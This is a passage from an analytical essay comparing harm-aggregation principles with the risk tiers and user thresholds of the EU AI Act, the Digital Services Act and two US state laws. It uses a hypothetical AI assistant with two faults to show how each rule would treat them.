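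Legislators can reply that a sudden disaster gives nobody a chance to correct the fault after the first death. If a fault kills one person a week, the company can correct it after the first few deaths, and the victims' families can sue. That is a good reason for special rules about sudden disasters, but it assumes that somebody notices that the separate deaths have the same cause.

The financial threshold creates the opposite problem for limited aggregation. Suppose a model steals $11 from each of 100 million bank accounts without any human directing it. The total is $1.1 billion, so the theft counts as a catastrophe, although most victims would hardly notice. An attack that kills exactly 50 people and does little damage to property does not count. The theft may well deserve a safety plan, but under limited aggregation it is hard to see why the attack does not.

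### A threshold based on users

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, imposes extra duties based on a service's number of users. The Commission designates a platform or search engine as "very large" if it has an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The company must then assess its systemic risks every year, reduce them and pay for an independent audit. The risks include effects on elections, public debate, public health, and users' physical and mental well-being.

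This threshold counts users, whether or not the platform harms them. A platform with 46 million well-informed users therefore has extra duties that a platform misleading all of its 44 million users does not. Full aggregationists have an obvious reason to consider size, but they would probably want the duties to increase more gradually.

Limited aggregation also supports a rule of this kind. Suppose recommendations on a typical platform gravely harm one user in five million. A platform with 45 million users would then have about nine grave victims, while one with 500,000 would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of having any. The number of users can therefore be a rough guide to the number of grave claims, even if trivial claims never count against grave ones.

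The 2026 regulation connects the two EU laws. The AI Office now supervises AI systems that are built into a very large platform or search engine, or that count as one themselves. Examination of such a system starts with the platform's own risk assessment and audit. The European Union justified the arrangement partly by these services' reach and their "potential to cause complex and large societal harms". The AI Act also has a smaller rule based on reach. When the Commission considers whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, it presumes wide reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

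### Two faults under four laws

Suppose an AI assistant gives slightly wrong answers about politicians to 100 million people, of whom 60 million use it every month in the EU. Its medication advice also leaves three people with permanent kidney damage. Each wrong answer has a strength of 0.1 on the invented scale, and each injury has a strength of 300. With *k* at 0.05, a claim needs a strength of 15 to count against an injury.

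| Rule | Three grave injuries | 100 million wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | 900 | 10 million, so these take priority |
| ARC | 900, so these take priority | Disregarded |
| AI Act, rules for the assistant | No duty to report them | The assistant must disclose that it is an AI |
| AI Act, rules for a model with systemic risk | The provider must report them to the AI Office | The provider must assess and reduce the risk if the effect on society is large enough |
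| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Too few victims, and none of the three causes | Not a kind of harm that counts |
| Digital Services Act | Part of the yearly assessment, as a risk to health | Part of the yearly assessment, as a risk to public debate |

The third row assumes that the company sells the assistant for general use, which puts the assistant in the transparency tier. The injuries fit the definition of a serious incident, but only providers of high-risk systems have to report under Article 73. If the company sold the same software to hospitals for sorting emergency patients, the software would be high-risk, and from December 2027 the company would have to report even one grave injury.

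The fourth row applies if the assistant runs on one of the most capable models. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that providers of models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover this duty. The last row applies only if the assistant counts as an online platform or search engine, or is part of one.

Both harms can therefore fall almost entirely outside the AI Act's tiers and the two state laws, and still come under the EU's rules for powerful models and large platforms. But if the engineers have time to fix only one fault, none of these laws determines which one they should fix. A company could comply with all of them and fix the wrong answers first because more users had complained.

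### Arguments over tiers

The main argument for tiers is that officials can administer them. A company can usually look up its tier before its product harms anyone. To apply ARC, an inspector would need to know the company's options, the strength of every claim and the value of *k*, and the company's lawyers could dispute each of these. A published list also makes it harder for a manager to get the verdict she wants by regrouping the options.

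So far, the EU's experience gives this argument only moderate support. In May 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and the missing standards were one reason for the postponement two months later. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, companies have more time to comply, but the rules are not much simpler.

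Tiers also direct effort towards grave harms. An inspector who spends an hour on a spam filter has an hour less for software that helps put people in jail. Here the claims of the people affected compete for her time, and limited aggregation supports leaving the spam filter alone. But tiers depend on how a system is used rather than on what each person loses, so they direct her only roughly to the people with the strongest claims.

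Cumulative harm is the hardest kind for this approach to catch. Ten employers can each buy a hiring tool that meets every high-risk requirement, and all ten can still reject the same woman. Below the high-risk tier, a system that harms its users slightly every day may never attract attention. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, but only within the eight existing areas, and it need not review those areas until August 2028.

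In its first annual review, the European Commission reported that member states generally thought it too early to change the list, since the high-risk rules did not yet apply. The Commission also consulted AI incident databases for evidence of harm, but these record sudden failures much better than slow ones. A review that relies on them is therefore likely to miss harms that the tiers also tend to leave out.

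Another objection is that tiers treat people's rights as tradable. Because the Act combines severity with probability, a system that occasionally violates somebody's rights may fall into a low tier, and large benefits to other people can help keep it there. This will disturb people who think rights limit what we may do for the general good.

Defenders can point out that the Act bans some practices outright, and that EU laws on data protection and discrimination apply to systems in every tier, so a low-risk classification does not excuse a company that breaks them. A low tier means only that legislators do not require special precautions in advance, and they could hardly require them for every product that might someday violate a right. This reply is weaker when victims cannot discover the violation, because they then depend more on precautions and inspections than on lawsuits. The objection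 also applies to ARC, which on the invented scale would let a person die to prevent eleven wrongful detentions.

Companies have an incentive to place their systems in a lower risk tier, and the Act gives them some discretion to do so. A provider may decide that a system on the high-risk list does not pose a significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this assessment, show it to the authorities on request and enter the system in an EU register. Until July 2026, the register entry also had to include a short summary of the provider's reasons. The European Union removed that requirement to reduce costs, so outsiders can now see which exemption a provider relies on but not why the provider thinks it applies.

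The Act contains some protection against abuse of this exemption. A system that profiles people cannot use it, so most software that scores job applicants or benefit claimants should be excluded. Authorities can also reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But they first have to suspect that something is wrong, and the provider's brief entry in the register gives them little information for judging this. They could audit a random sample of the exemptions, just as the ten employers could reread a random sample of the applications their shared model had rejected.
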